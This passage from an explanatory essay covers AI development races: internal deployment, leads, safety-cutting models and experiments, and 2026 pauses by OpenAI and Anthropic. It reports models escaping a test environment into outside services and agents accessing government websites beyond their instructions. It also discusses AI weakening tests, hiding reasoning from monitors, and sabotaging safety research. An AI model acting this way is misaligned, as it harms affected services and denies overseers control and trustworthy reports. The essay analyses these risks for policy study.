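A developer with an excellent automated researcher could sell access to it, but then its competitors could use it too. The alternative is internal deployment, where the developer uses the system inside the company before releasing it, or never releases it. This already happens to some extent. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the model's public debut.

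In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to, and nine were academics. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. According to the main text, 20 gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such systems. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep the systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

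The two counts may reflect slightly different questions, and neither shows what AI researchers in general believe. The sample was small and not random, most of the people invited did not take part, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful than the counts.

Twelve participants mentioned the risk of helping competitors. Ten mentioned scarce compute, since chips can't serve customers and run research experiments at the same time. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six raised security concerns, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's outputs.

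The strongest pressure on AI companies to sell access to their systems rather than hoard them is the need for money, which ten participants brought up. A startup founder thought that researchers preoccupied with superintelligence forget that the companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. Others pointed out that customers know far more than AI companies do about every field except AI, so selling access may create more value. Seven participants expected the government to step in if a company kept something so powerful to itself.

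Companies can partly avoid the choice by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. This seems the most likely outcome, because it brings in revenue without giving competitors the full research advantage. Outsiders would then not know how capable the best version is. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it, and that existing reporting rules don't adequately cover internal research. Competitors who can't tell how far ahead the leader is may race to close a lead that doesn't exist.

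### What narrows a lead

So far, leads in AI have been short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about seven months behind, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Three of the people Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that any company could keep an advantage for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and different teams discover the same things independently. Rivals can also learn from a released model's outputs, or use the model in their own research. They are automating their research too, so a rival close behind should soon get a similar speed-up.

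These channels might be too slow in an intelligence explosion. A three-month lag is worth a factor of 1.6 today. If progress were ten times faster, rivals would have to cut the lag to about nine days to keep that factor the same. AI could help them reproduce results faster, but hiring someone from a competitor would still take weeks or months. Rivals also couldn't distill a model that the leader never released. Comparisons of released models could understate the gap, since they leave out unreleased systems.

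Theft can close most of the gap between a leader and a rival in a day. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security by mid-2026 can resist top criminal groups but not a determined state. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached even that level, because they are not yet secure against today's AI agents. If that is right, a leader would struggle to keep its best model from a capable government, and a lead based only on software might not last long.

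But a thief gets the software without the chips to run it on. The AI Futures Project considers 12% of the world total a reasonable estimate of China's AI compute, though it admits that it doesn't have a good sense of the amount. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer could run fewer copies of a stolen model and fewer experiments, so it would start falling behind again, as DeepCent does. More chips can make up for a small software lag but not a huge one. If compute and software were interchangeable, a rival would need 1.6 times the leader's compute to cancel out a three-month lag today, but 100 times as much as the leader during the fast period.

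A developer is therefore most likely to gain a decisive lead if it has more compute than its rivals, keeps its best systems secret and can protect them from theft. An American company might meet these conditions against China, but its lead over another American company with similar compute looks much less secure. Even then, the lead would become decisive only if progress ran at close to ten times today's pace for months, which might not happen for the reasons given in the previous section.

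### Whether a rival would act first

A state that expected to lose the race might try to stop it instead. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. They also see good reasons why AI might not lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

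On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might do so again to avoid a permanent disadvantage. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a near-perfect missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those directed by a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

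A deliberate attack to stop an intelligence explosion seems unlikely while nobody can show that an explosion is under way. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Secrecy could hide this, but it could also lead a government to believe that an explosion had started when it hadn't. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missiles are to count, and a government that thought it was three months behind would have little time to check.

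## Whether competition makes developers cut corners on safety

If a three-month lead could be decisive, a developer that spends three months on safety testing could lose the race. The last premise of the argument is that developers will therefore test less than they should. Game theory clearly explains why they might, but the behaviour of real companies is more mixed.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

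A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

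*s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and µ is how much skill matters. The risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as skill matters more, because a team then gains less by taking risks.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the risk of being overtaken limits how careful that team can be. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because the runner-up then has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, *s* is also 0.1, and the winner accepts a 90% risk of disaster.

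The formulas give the following risks when µ is 2, so that the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

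In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. But it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

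This complicates the case for more openness about AI research. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, but close rivals could then see exactly how close they are to each other. Armstrong and colleagues also point out, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust necessary for an agreement. Openness may still be worth the risk, because an agreement could take the teams out of this equilibrium altogether.

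The model assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, including that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that there are no regulators or customers. A real company can lose business or face lawsuits if its AI misbehaves, so some precautions pay for themselves. On the other hand, real developers may underestimate the risk they are taking, while the teams in the model know it exactly. The model explains how sensible people could end up taking terrible risks, but it does not support any particular percentage for the risk.

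### An experiment with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers race each other, each playing the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

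Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At a 90% maximum, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, compared with 6.8 if both always chose unsafe. But a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival could expect 5.4, slightly less than if they had also chosen unsafe.

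The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who had just chosen safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe next if their rival had just chosen unsafe. In the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the effect of the rival's choice narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

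Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the title, but the evidence is weak. It was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Both results apply only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. After a player had chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe than players who were ahead.

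The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show whether having one made people less careful. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The volunteers, who played for £2, also had no board, regulator or worried employees to answer to, as a company might. At most, the results make it a little more plausible that recklessness spreads when rivals can see it.

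### What automated research adds

Competition tempts companies to skimp on testing in many industries. Automated research makes the temptation stronger because the same delay puts a developer further behind when progress is faster.

It also leaves fewer people who understand the work. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. When the company tried this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That makes it useful, but a company in a hurry might use it to replace human reviewers rather than to help them.

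The most worrying difference is that an AI doing AI research helps build its own successor. A misaligned system could pass on its aims or weaken the tests meant to detect them. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound over generations, while people understand less and less of it.

People might miss this even if they looked for it. Developers currently read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and they avoid training on that reasoning so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this method is becoming less reliable, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

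### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI has slowed down twice for safety reasons. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

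OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It had evidently underestimated the danger of the rest, though nobody outside the company can tell whether competition contributed to this.

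On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over such concerns.

In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures from OpenAI, which cover only certain reinforcement learning work, imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in that category and that the total fell by only about 2%.

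This was not necessarily cutting corners, since the restrictions were meant for Astra and the other models may have been safe to work on. But it shows that a company can restrict its most dangerous model without slowing its overall research much. Methods developed on the other models could also help improve Astra later.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

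These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the premise, that a developer in a race will never give up time for safety. OpenAI gave up weeks while its rivals were free to continue. But it paused only after things had gone wrong, and pausing after a failure works only if people can recover from the first serious one. OpenAI was also under pressure from its own people as well as from competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and public warnings by former researchers. Companies with less outspoken staff might behave differently.

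### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

But the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to remain more careful than the other developer.

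The clause is partly reasonable, because withholding a dangerous capability protects people less if anyone can already get it elsewhere. It also can't start a race to the bottom if every developer follows the same rule, because another developer has to drop its safeguards first. But one careless developer is enough to start one, and OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether the conditions were met. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

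Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in a similar direction. In February 2026, the company dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short, partly because it thought that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. This is more direct evidence for the premise than OpenAI's clause. Competition helped persuade Anthropic to give up a promise that could have lost it the lead, though it did not make the company abandon safety work.

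### Using automated research for safety

The main counterargument is that AI can automate safety research too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. If safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, a faster race would not necessarily be more dangerous.

The best evidence for this is the Anthropic experiment in which agents far outdid two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. That problem matters a great deal for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and the agents had a score to maximise, which many safety questions lack. A developer can measure whether a model has become faster, but a model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have recognised the tests.

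People would probably have to judge some safety results themselves, which limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose AI makes all capability research and 80% of safety research ten times faster, while people do the remaining 20% of safety research at their old speed. Safety research as a whole then goes only about 3.6 times faster. A developer could compensate by giving safety a larger share of its agents and chips, but competition discourages this.

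A misaligned AI could also do safety research badly on purpose, as Agent-4 appears to do in *AI 2027*. Automated safety research is most promising while people can still check it, which is a good reason to do as much of it as possible early. OpenAI writes that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

### Whether anyone can slow down

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody can yet meet that condition. Several companies in more than one country would have to stop, and each would need proof that the others had. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

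Verification is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the same chips have many harmless uses. A developer that cheated could come out of the pause in the lead. Anthropic points out that countries have verified arms treaties before, but took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that inspectors would also need to monitor all of a company's computing power, because if they checked only that work on one model had stopped, they could miss the same chips being used for another.

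By September, support for slowing down had spread. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies at a staff meeting, though agreement might be difficult. Later that month, according to Beaumont, Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown because companies lacked adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. Pachocki wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce shared safety standards so that companies wouldn't have to trust each other's good intentions.

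On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the safety check. Competitors would find these details the hardest to agree on.

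Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious problem for the measure, but not for the idea of shared limits.

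Other people oppose any slowdown. Anthropic itself warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Some American leaders worry most about China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A slowdown would also delay medical advances and better defences against cyberattacks, and those delays, unlike an intelligence explosion, are certain. If companies kept buying chips during a long pause, progress could jump when the pause ended.

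The worry about less cautious rivals is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but a much weaker one against a pause that everyone can verify. The objection that delay does harm applies to both, and its strength depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is. Neither objection has much force against pauses like OpenAI's, which lasted about two weeks each and didn't need anyone else's agreement.
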